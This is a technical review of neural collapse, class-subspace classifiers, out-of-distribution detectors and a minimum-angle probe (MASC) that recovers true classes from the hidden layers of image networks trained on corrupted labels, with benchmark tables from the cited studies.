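q = −1/(C − 1)

This gives 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three, about 96 degrees for ten and just over 90 degrees for 1,000. Each is the largest angle possible for that number of equally spaced vectors.

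The fourth property follows from the others. The squared distance from an activation vector x to a class mean is

‖x − μ_c‖² = ‖x − μ_G‖² − 2m_cᵀ(x − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖²

The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest class is therefore the one with the largest m_cᵀ(x − μ_G). That class also has the highest score when the output weights are proportional to m_c and the biases match. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the output layer is the best possible linear classifier, judged by either squared error or the width of the margin between classes.

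"Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training" (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports results from 480 networks, covering three families of convolutional network and seven image collections. The spread within classes kept shrinking relative to the distances between class means long after the training error had nearly reached zero. On test images, the networks' predictions increasingly matched those of the nearest-class-mean rule. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points over this last phase of training. It fell in three of the 21 combinations of network and image collection, two of them on ImageNet, so collapse is at best weak evidence that a network will do better on new images.

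Later work narrowed the claim. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, did not show the same collapse on test images. It also describes cases in which networks with more collapse on the training set performed worse on new images or tasks. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero.

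The match between the output weights and the centred class means also varies with the type of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the mismatch on a scale where zero is perfect alignment. It was between 0.03 and 0.13 in convolutional networks trained from scratch, and between 0.85 and 1.27 in vision transformers. The vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had been pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on the task. The paper also cites evidence that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge.

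Papyan and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer. The linear probes suggest that the classes gradually separate in the layers before it. But a linear probe can separate two widely spread classes, so a falling error doesn't prove that the spread within classes is shrinking. In ResNet-50, the probe three blocks before the end still misclassified 51 percent of new images, so any collapse at that depth was probably far from complete.

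### When a class subspace becomes a line

Neural collapse has a simple consequence for class subspaces. The table that uncentred principal component analysis uses for class c is

A_c = S_c + μ_cμ_cᵀ

where S_c is the covariance matrix of the class. Under full collapse S_c is zero, which leaves A_c = μ_cμ_cᵀ. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of μ_c, so its rank is one. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is ‖μ_c‖², and the eigenvector is the unit vector u_c = μ_c/‖μ_c‖. The class subspace is therefore the line through the origin and the class mean, whatever share of the variance the user decides to keep.

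Three rules now become almost the same. The minimum-angle rule picks the class with the largest |u_cᵀx|, while the nearest class direction and nearest class mean by cosine rules both pick the class with the largest u_cᵀx. The rules can disagree only if some u_cᵀx is negative. Many networks replace negative values with zero before the last hidden layer's output, so the activations, class means and dot products there are never negative, and the three rules give identical answers.

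In practice the collapse is never complete. If the total variance within a class is no more than 1/99 of the squared length of the class mean, the first component still explains at least 99 percent of the uncentred variance, so a 99 percent threshold keeps only that component. When the class is more spread out, the threshold may keep more components, and the minimum-angle rule starts to use directions that the other two rules leave out.

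Full neural collapse doesn't guarantee that the class means lie on different lines through the origin. Suppose two tight clusters are centred at (3, 0) and (6, 0). Their overall mean is (4.5, 0), so the centred means are (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), which have equal lengths and are 180 degrees apart, as collapse requires. Assigning each point to the nearest class mean separates the clusters perfectly, but no rule based on angles from the origin can separate them, because both means point in the same direction.

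Subtracting the overall mean first would make the two class directions opposite. This would help the rule that uses signed directions, but the minimum-angle rule would still fail because it ignores sign. With more classes this problem disappears, because the centred lines are 60 degrees apart for three classes and about 84 degrees for ten.

Without centring, the angles depend on how far the whole data set lies from the origin. Suppose ten classes have fully collapsed, their centred means have length 1, and the overall mean has length 3 and is at right angles to them. The cosine between two uncentred class means is then (9 − 1/9)/10, which gives an angle of about 27 degrees, compared with 96 degrees after centring. The classes are equally distinct in both cases, but without centring they would seem much closer to someone who looked only at the angles between class subspaces.

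Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, tested directly whether the angle between two subspaces affects how well a probe can read them. They showed images of black and white dots to 12 types of network, then used principal component analysis of averaged activations to fit one subspace to the number of dots and another to the proportion that were white. In all 12 types, the first principal angle between the two subspaces was larger in networks trained on photographs than in networks with random weights.

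Cho and colleagues then altered the activations of the trained networks to change this angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction. The accuracy of linear probes hardly changed, but removing one subspace did less harm to the decoding of the other quantity when the angle was larger. Increasing the spread of the activations around their averages did lower accuracy. They fitted new probes after each alteration, and a new linear probe can correct for the angle between two subspaces. The minimum-angle rule makes no such correction, so it could be more sensitive to the angle than these results suggest.

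Collapse also limits what a probe of the last hidden layer can add. If the network already assigns inputs to the nearest class mean, a probe that does much the same will mostly reproduce the network's predictions. A class-subspace probe is more likely to reveal something different in earlier layers, or where collapse is incomplete.

### Detecting inputs of no known class

A network trained to recognise ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels even to a picture of something else. Detecting such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection, and it resembles the task SIMCA performs for chemists. The simplest detector rejects an input if the network's highest class probability is low, but networks often give one class a high probability even for images unlike any in their training set.

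Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, trained networks to place each class on its own line. Their reasoning was that a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never falls on a particular line. They supported it with the same Bhattacharyya bound that Huang and colleagues used for class subspaces. Suppose a known class has variance 1 in one direction and ε² in another, while unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but variance 1 in both. If the two kinds of input are equally common,

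error ≤ ½ [(1 + ε²) / 2ε]^(−1/2)

The bound is 22 percent for ε = 0.1 and 7 percent for ε = 0.01. Adding thin directions lowers the bound much more than shrinking ε does. With ten thin directions instead of one, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 0.015 percent.

To produce the lines, Zaeemzadeh and colleagues changed the last layer of the network. They gave each class a fixed unit vector w_c, at right angles to all the others, and did not let training alter it. The probability of class c depends only on the angle θ_c between the activation vector and w_c:

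p_c = exp(|cos θ_c|) / Σ_j exp(|cos θ_j|)

Because of the absolute value, a vector and its opposite fit a class equally well, so the class forms a line rather than a direction. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, even a perfectly aligned example gets a probability of only 23 percent when there are ten classes. The loss therefore never becomes negligible, and training keeps pulling examples towards their lines.

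The test for new inputs is a minimum-angle rule with a threshold. After training, the researchers compute the first uncentred component v_c of each class's activation vectors, which represents the class better than w_c because the alignment isn't perfect. For a new input they find

φ = min over c of arccos(|xᵀv_c| / ‖x‖)

They repeat this with 50 slightly different versions of the network, with weights sampled from an estimate of their uncertainty, and count how often φ is below the threshold. About 98 percent of CIFAR-10 images lay within 2 degrees of a class line, and the best threshold for every set of unfamiliar images was between 1.3 and 2 degrees.

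Each figure below is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. CIFAR-100 is an image collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, highest probability | CIFAR-10, class lines | CIFAR-100, highest probability | CIFAR-100, class lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 9.0 | 66.6 | 41.7 |
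| TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6 | 7.6 | 79.2 | 29.4 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.0 | 2.8 | 74.0 | 38.8 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 35.0 | 3.4 | 82.2 | 20.3 |

The special training accounts for less of the improvement than the table suggests. Another measure of detection, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent. For CIFAR-10 against resized TinyImageNet, using the highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 91.0 percent. Measuring angles to the class components in an ordinarily trained network gave 95.2 percent. Training the classes onto perpendicular lines raised this to 95.9 percent, and adding the 50 network versions raised it to 98.5 percent. More than half of the total gain came from applying the angle test to an ordinary network, which makes sense if ordinary training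 already gathers each class around a line.

The special training also lowered accuracy on familiar images from 96.0 to 95.4 percent. On one collection of human action videos, the method wrongly accepted 71.6 percent of unfamiliar actions, compared with 86.3 percent when the highest probability was used instead. On another collection, it did slightly worse than the highest probability, with 84.5 percent compared with 82.0 percent.

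### Mahalanobis distance and residuals

Mahalanobis distance is the distance to a class mean that Gaussian classifiers use, which gives more weight to directions with little variation. The usual detector scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest class,

min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within classes, shared by all of them. In the comparison by Zaeemzadeh and colleagues, this detector beat the class lines on every pair of image collections. On CIFAR-100, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is at best 1, ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, against 0.77 to 0.89 for the lines. But its settings had been tuned on some of the unfamiliar images, which the line method never used.

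A third approach fits one subspace to all the classes together and measures what falls outside it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first moves the origin so that the output layer needs no bias terms, then computes uncentred principal components from 200,000 training images. A new input's residual score is the length of the part of its activation that lies outside the subspace. This part may not affect the network's output. If a layer of 2,048 numbers feeds 1,000 class scores, for example, at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any score.

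The residual has the opposite weakness, because it ignores which class an input resembles. ViM, short for Virtual-logit Matching, combines both kinds of evidence by treating "none of these" as an extra class with the score α‖r‖. The constant α makes this score as large, on average over training images, as the highest of the ordinary class scores z_c. The softmax probability of the extra class ranks inputs in the same order as

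α‖r‖ − ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

An input is thus suspicious if it has a large remainder or low scores for all the known classes. Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unfamiliar images. The AUROC percentages include two of those sets separately for the convolutional network:

| Detector | Textures | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Average of four, convolutional network | Average of four, vision transformer |
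|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.8 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Residual | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 | 92.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 96.0 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

Textures leave large residuals because they look unlike photographs of objects. The iNaturalist pictures left the smallest residuals of the four sets, and on them the residual alone was a worse score than the highest class probability. On the transformer, ViM beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points. Mahalanobis distance also depended strongly on the choice of layer. When Wang and colleagues included earlier layers of the convolutional network, its average fell to 56 percent, close to chance.

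### How the detectors rank in recent benchmarks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors on networks trained on four image collections, and divided the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by how closely they resembled the familiar ones. They left out the method of Zaeemzadeh and colleagues, which requires a specially trained network, but included CTM, a closely related method that scores an input by its cosine with the nearest class mean and works on ordinary networks.

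On VGG-13, a convolutional network, detectors based on the class scores did best for the near group, and CTM was repeatedly among the best for the middle and far groups. CTM was also the strongest single detector to use throughout when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier moved to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. On vision transformers, methods that measure a remainder did best. A kernel version of the residual was among the best for the middle group on three of the four collections, and the residual and ViM were prominent for the far group.

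Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the top group on these collections. A version that first scales activation vectors to length 1 improved on it in 93 percent of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61 percent on transformers. On networks trained on ImageNet, the scaled version was the best detector in 34 percent of cases, more often than any other method, while the original was best in 6 percent. Vector length therefore seems to explain much of the original method's poor performance on large collections.

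These rankings are consistent with neural collapse. If each class has shrunk to a point, its mean direction describes it almost completely, and CTM does well. If the classes are still spread out, as in the transformers, a subspace can capture variation that a single direction misses. Across differently trained networks, those with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. These correlations don't establish that collapse causes the rankings. A rule for choosing detectors from collapse measurements worked when transferred from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, but on transformers and ImageNet networks it did about as well as a random selection of the same size.

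The benchmark also directly tests separate subspaces for each class. The ordinary reconstruction error uses principal components of all classes together. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replaced these with the components of the network's predicted class, centred on that class's mean, much as CLAFIC-µ does. Detection improved in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. The same change made CTM worse on convolutional networks, where the class mean may already contain most of the useful information.

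Researchers have continued to build subspaces into training. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a subspace from labels the method generates itself, instead of forcing the classes into unrelated subspaces. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) learns one subspace for familiar data and another for a collection of outliers, and detects unfamiliar inputs by their reconstruction errors. To keep the two subspaces apart, it penalises the sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂, where U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces. That sum equals Σ cos²θ_i over the principal angles θ_i, so the penalty is zero only when the subspaces are orthogonal. Unlike the method of Zaeemzadeh and colleagues, this one needs outliers during training, and its success may depend on how closely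 those outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later.

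## The minimum-angle probe on networks trained with wrong labels

A class-subspace probe is most useful when a network's own answers are unreliable, as they are after training on wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy start from a 2017 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that large networks can learn randomly shuffled labels almost perfectly. A shuffled label has no relation to the image's content, so the network has to memorise each image's label. When only some labels are wrong, the network can learn the real classes from the correct labels but still has to memorise the wrong ones.

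Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and mostly memorise later. Accuracy on correctly labelled test examples peaks in the early epochs (passes through the training set), then falls as the network fits the wrong labels.

The fall has two possible explanations. Training may change all the hidden layers to fit the wrong labels, so that none of them still separates the true classes. Or the hidden layers may still separate the true classes, and the errors arise only in the last steps before the network's output.

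Most studies of where memorisation happens point to the later layers. In 2021, Cory Stephenson and colleagues concluded in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that it happens mainly in the deeper layers and barely affects the early ones. Their analysis predicts that resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training would restore test accuracy. (Ketha and Ramaswamy describe this result as resetting the early layers instead.) In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta and colleagues (2026) joined early and deeper layers trained on different labels. The combined network could not memorise perfectly when its early layers came from training on noisy labels and its deeper layers from training on clean labels. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2023) instead traced memorisation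 to a few units spread over all the layers.

### The algorithm

Ketha and Ramaswamy released their paper in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They call their probe the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier, or MASC. (An unrelated algorithm by Mhaskar and colleagues has the same abbreviation.) For one layer of a trained network, it works as follows:

1. Run the training set through the network and record the layer's activation vector for each example. Group the vectors by their training labels, including the wrong ones.
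2. Add the negative of every vector to its group, so that each group has a mean of exactly zero.
3. Run principal component analysis on each enlarged group, and keep enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance. They span the class subspace.
4. Record the activation vector x of a new example and project it onto every class subspace.
5. Compute the angle between x and each projection, and assign the example to the class with the smallest angle.

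The probe treats each layer separately. It learns from the same wrong labels as the network, so it has no more information about the true classes than the network had during training.

MASC is CLAFIC applied to activation vectors. MASC adds the negative of each vector before principal component analysis, which is equivalent to uncentred principal component analysis of the original vectors, the method CLAFIC uses to find its class subspaces. MASC then picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the test vector, while CLAFIC picks the one onto which the vector has the longest projection, and this is always the same class. The variance threshold was also already a standard way to choose the dimensions of CLAFIC's subspaces.

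Ketha and Ramaswamy started from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that high-dimensional data usually lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension. Fitting a curved surface to each class takes a lot of computation, so they fitted flat subspaces instead. They don't cite Watanabe, Oja or other work on CLAFIC.

Because the two methods are the same, CLAFIC's known weaknesses, such as its bias towards classes with more dimensions, apply to MASC too.

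### Networks and labels

The experiments cover eight pairs of network and image collection. The simplest network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It has four hidden layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units. The others are a small convolutional network (CNN), the larger convolutional network AlexNet, and ResNet-18, which Ketha and Ramaswamy added for the published version. The image collections include Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes.

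The corruption degree p is the probability with which each training label is replaced by one drawn at random from all c classes. The draw sometimes returns the original label, so the expected share of labels that change is

p − p/c

With ten classes and a corruption degree of 80 percent, 72 percent of the labels change. Among the images of the digit 3, for example, about 28 percent keep the label 3, and each of the nine wrong labels goes to about 8 percent. The correct label is still the most common one, which is a large part of why probes can resist this kind of noise. At 100 percent, the labels contain no information about the images. The test labels are always correct.

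Ketha and Ramaswamy trained three copies of each network at corruption degrees of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, but didn't train ResNet-18 at 100 percent. They trained each network until it fitted at least 99 percent of its training labels or had completed 500 epochs. Some networks never reached 99 percent. At 80 percent corruption, the CNN fitted 92 percent of the Fashion-MNIST labels, and at 100 percent it fitted only 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels. Most networks had no dropout, a common technique against overfitting, so they score lower than they would with standard training, even on clean labels.

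### What the probe recovers

The table shows test accuracy, first for the network's own output and then for the probe on its best layer. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Network and images | 20% corruption | 40% corruption | 60% corruption | 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| CNN, MNIST | 87.5 → 96.1 | 69.4 → 95.2 | 47.1 → 93.6 | 28.3 → 85.2 |
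| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 → 53.4 | 40.4 → 50.2 | 30.6 → 44.9 | 19.7 → 32.4 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 → 61.9 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 18.3 → 29.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 9.7 → 12.4 | 5.4 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 |

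According to the paper's text, the MLP trained on MNIST at 80 percent corruption got 34 percent of new digits right. The paper's table of averages gives 32.1 percent.

The probe is more accurate than the network in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception is ResNet-18 at 20 percent corruption, where the probe is 0.3 points worse. The gains are largest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are easy to tell apart. On Tiny ImageNet at 80 percent corruption, both the network and the probe are close to the 0.5 percent accuracy expected from guessing.

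Ketha and Ramaswamy also express the probe's advantage as a percentage of the network's accuracy, which can make a small improvement look large. For the MLP on MNIST at 80 percent corruption, the gain is 51 points, or 160 percent of the network's accuracy. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the gain is only 1.5 points, yet this is 45 percent of the network's accuracy.

The probe's accuracies are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer by its accuracy on the same test images. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 83 percent has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so picking the best of a few layers can't explain a gain of 51 points. It could easily explain the 0.1-point gain on Tiny ImageNet.

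In principle, choosing a layer doesn't require any correct labels. Suppose the researchers set aside some training images, with their corrupted labels, and use them to fit neither the network nor the probe. If a layer's probe has true accuracy a, it will agree with the corrupted labels on an expected share of

(1 − p)a + p/c

of those images. This rises with a, so the layer that agrees most often should also be the most accurate. At 80 percent corruption with ten classes, a probe with 83 percent accuracy would agree with about 25 percent of the corrupted labels, and one with 32 percent accuracy with about 14 percent.

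The probe can also reproduce the wrong labels. On the later layers of most networks, it assigns nearly all the training images to their corrupted label, but many new images to their true class. This can happen because training moves the activation vectors of memorised images towards the wrong class's subspace, but does not directly push those of new images there.

In the MLP's 512-unit layer, the probe gives over 90 percent of the MNIST training images their true label at 40 percent corruption. Only about 64 percent of the labels are still correct, so the probe must be correcting most of the wrong ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy also mention about 60 percent for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, 60.4 percent of the labels are still correct, and a probe that repeated every corrupted label would do just as well, so this figure is not evidence of correction.

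### Keeping fewer components

In cleanly trained networks, the 99 percent threshold keeps far fewer components than the layer has units. As corruption increases, the number of components rises for the MLPs and for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST. This makes sense because each group of training examples now contains images from every class, so it varies in more directions. The number of components also differs less between classes, which should reduce the bias towards classes with more components. In the AlexNet networks, the number of components falls instead.

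Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the probe with thresholds of 75, 50 and 25 percent, and with a single component per class. On MNIST with the MLP and on Fashion-MNIST, the smaller subspaces often beat the 99 percent subspaces across several layers. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the 99 percent threshold worked best at 20 and 40 percent corruption. In several networks, a single component per class beat every other setting.

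The single-component result suggests that much of the useful information lies in one direction per class. With one component, the probe is often close to choosing the class whose mean is nearest by cosine similarity, because most of the layers in these experiments have no negative activations. Each comparison used one trained network and five repetitions of the probe, so the comparisons don't show how much the best threshold varies between networks.

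### Subspaces fitted with the true labels

To find out how much the wrong labels harm the probe itself, Ketha and Ramaswamy regrouped the activation vectors by their true labels and fitted new subspaces, without changing the networks. The table compares the two kinds of probe at 80 percent corruption with the output of a network trained on clean labels.

| Network and images | Probe fitted with corrupted labels | Probe fitted with true labels | Output of cleanly trained network |
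|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 83.4 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| CNN, MNIST | 85.2 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.9 | 65.8 | 80.0 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 56.4 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 43.7 | 75.0 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 36.8 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.8 | 2.3 | 15.9 |

On MNIST, the true-label probe comes within about three points of a cleanly trained network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the CNN, the gap is 31 points, so either noisy training has damaged the hidden layers or the probe can't recover all the information they contain. The largest relative gain over a network's own output is 338 percent, for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rises from 3.4 to 15.0 percent.

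At 20 percent corruption, using true labels improves the probe by at most 2.3 points, so wrong labels do very little harm to the probe itself when corruption is this low.

The true-label probe also works on networks trained at 100 percent corruption, whose own output is no better than guessing. It reached 95 percent accuracy on MNIST with the MLP, 69 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 4 percent on CIFAR-100. These accuracies can't come from the training labels, which contained no information about the true classes.

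Other researchers had already found true classes in networks trained on noisy labels. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) fits a probability model to the hidden features of such a network without retraining the network. The paper reports that correctly labelled examples of a class tend to cluster, while wrongly labelled ones lie outside the cluster.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, fitted linear probes to hidden layers using a small set of clean labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, convolutional networks usually had more informative hidden layers than MLPs. Probes on the MLPs were sometimes less accurate than the network's own output.

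Li and colleagues also trained networks with DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing. In one CIFAR-100 test, they changed 80 percent of the labels to the next class in the list. A ResNet trained this way classified only 0.2 percent of test images correctly, but a linear probe fitted with clean labels reached 76.1 percent. The network had evidently learned to separate the classes but assigned most of them the wrong label, which a probe fitted with true labels can easily correct.

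The true classes can also disappear from a hidden layer. Li and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 in which the correct label was the position of a coloured pixel and the wrong label was the object in the picture. After DivideMix training on only the wrong labels, a probe with clean labels recovered the pixel's position with 99.7 percent accuracy from an MLP but only 10.2 percent from a convolutional network, no better than guessing. The wrong labels followed a pattern that the convolutional network could learn. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested only random errors, so their results may not apply to ordinary labelling mistakes, where people tend to confuse similar classes.

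### The untrained network as a control

As a control, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the same probe to untrained networks with random weights, using the same corrupted labels. These networks' own outputs were at chance level. At corruption degrees above 20 percent, the probe on the untrained network was more accurate than the output of the trained network.

So a probe can beat the network's output even if training has added nothing useful to the hidden layers. The probe shows that training has helped only if it does better on the trained network than on the untrained one. It usually did better in at least one layer. The exceptions were the MLP on MNIST and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80 percent corruption, and the CNN on Fashion-MNIST at 100 percent.

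The first exception affects the paper's most striking example, the rise from 32 to 83 percent on MNIST. The rise still shows that the hidden layers contain information that the network's output doesn't use. But it isn't evidence that training on the noisy labels made the digits easier to recognise, because the probe did at least as well with random weights.

The evidence is stronger with true-label subspaces. For every network tested, the probe was more accurate on at least one trained layer than on the untrained network. This test is lenient when there are several layers to choose from, but the result still counts against the idea that training with wrong labels destroys the true classes throughout the network.

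Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared hidden layers without fitting a classifier. Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether neighbours in one set of activation vectors are also neighbours in another. For each of N examples, they find the nearest neighbour in set A, then rank its distance among all the distances from that example in set B. The imbalance is

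Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B

A value near 0 means that A predicts which examples are close together in B, and a value near 1 means that A gives no information about B. The measure is asymmetric, so A may predict B better than B predicts A.

The experiments used a single-hidden-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When the networks were very wide, the hidden-layer activations of a network trained on clean labels could be predicted almost perfectly from those of a network trained on moderately noisy labels, and vice versa. The noise mainly affected the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores, which supports the explanation that the network goes wrong close to its output.

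But a very wide layer may also seem robust to label noise simply because training has changed the information it carries very little. Umar and colleagues found that, as networks and training sets grew, hidden layers trained on clean labels came to carry nearly the same information as layers with random weights.

They also trained MNIST networks on completely random labels and then fitted classifiers to the hidden layer using the true labels. These classifiers did worse than classifiers fitted to the hidden layer of networks with random weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy found the opposite in at least one layer of each network they tested. Their networks had more layers, and a deep network may preserve information about the true classes in one layer while losing it in another. Both results are compatible with moderate label noise leaving most of this information intact and completely random labels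 sometimes causing substantial loss.

### Early stopping

Test accuracy peaks early, so a simpler remedy is to stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels, which requires no probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared this with MASC and found that early stopping often matches or beats the probe's accuracy. The probe's advantage is that it works on a finished network when no earlier version is available.

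Early stopping doesn't explain why the information remains at the end of training. Ketha and Ramaswamy leave open whether the early peak comes from the same arrangement of subspaces that MASC detects later. The related paper *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) tracks the probe's accuracy during training.

### Relabelling the training set

If the probe recovers true classes, it might also repair the training labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy used 20 percent of the test images to choose the best layer. They replaced every training label with the probe's prediction from that layer and continued training the network on the new labels for up to 30 epochs. They used the same 20 percent to decide when to stop and measured the result on the other 80 percent, so that the final score came from images they had not used to choose the layer.

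Retraining improved test accuracy for the MLP on MNIST and for the CNN on all three of its datasets, sometimes by a large margin. It made little difference for the MLP on CIFAR-10 or AlexNet on CIFAR-100, and it occasionally lowered accuracy. The retrained networks were generally no more accurate than the probe that supplied their labels.

The next table shows the percentage of wrong training labels that the probe corrected when fitted with corrupted labels.

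| Network and images | 20% corruption | 40% corruption | 60% corruption | 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 77.6 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| CNN, MNIST | 93.7 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

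At 80 percent corruption, the probes for the two MNIST networks are about equally accurate on new digits, but the CNN's probe corrects 72 percent of the wrong training labels and the MLP's only 8 percent. This is probably because, in the layer chosen for the MLP, the memorised images have already moved to the subspaces of their wrong labels. A probe that is accurate on new images may therefore be unable to find the mistakes in the network's training set.

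Relabelling can also make the labels worse. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20 percent corruption, the probe corrected 6 percent of the wrong labels but made 24 percent of the correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels almost doubled. At higher corruption degrees, the retrained AlexNet did slightly better on the test images even though its new labels contained more errors. Ketha and Ramaswamy advise against retraining on a probe's labels without validation and human oversight, because it could reinforce systematic mistakes.

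### Memorising with a cleanly trained network

In the reverse experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy took a network trained on correct labels and then shuffled the training labels. They grouped the network's activation vectors by shuffled label, fitted a class subspace to each group, and tested whether the probe could reproduce the shuffled labels.

With ten classes and 80 percent corruption, a network that gives every training image its true label agrees with about 28 percent of the shuffled labels. For the MLP on MNIST, the probe's agreement was only 3 percent higher than the network's in relative terms, at about 29 percent of the labels. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 50 percent higher, at about 42 percent. For the MLP on CIFAR-10, it was 256 percent higher, so the probe reproduced nearly all the shuffled labels.

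AlexNet had the largest relative gains, at 395 percent on CIFAR-100 and 390 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that networks with high test accuracy have hidden layers that resist memorisation, while those with modest accuracy have layers that make it easier.

The size of AlexNet's layers may also explain its result. Both image collections have 500 training images per class, and some of AlexNet's layers output 4,096 numbers. A subspace of 500 dimensions can contain 500 such vectors exactly, whatever their labels are. With a 99 percent threshold, a class subspace may pass very close to all the examples used to fit it, so the probe can reproduce their labels even if the network has learned nothing about them. Running the same test on untrained networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

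Many of these probes also did well on new images, despite the shuffled labels. On AlexNet in particular, their test accuracy often approached or exceeded that of the network trained with correct labels. At least for a class-subspace probe, it is therefore possible to reproduce wrong labels on the training set and still recognise new images correctly.

### A parallel in animal brains

Ketha and Ramaswamy compare their results with a puzzle in neuroscience. Keiji Miura and colleagues (2012) recorded neurons in the olfactory system of rats, and Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in the visual system of mice. In both cases, a decoder that used only some of the neurons in a brain area was more accurate on new trials than the trained animal's behaviour, even though the animal was motivated to do well.

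In both the animals and the networks, internal signals contain more information about the right answer than the responses do. But the causes may be quite different. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained their networks to give wrong answers, while the animals were learning a task they were motivated to get right. An animal also has to turn what it perceives into a movement, and attention or habit can affect its choice. Ketha and Ramaswamy present the similarity as a possible link between brains and machines, with a mechanism that is still unknown.

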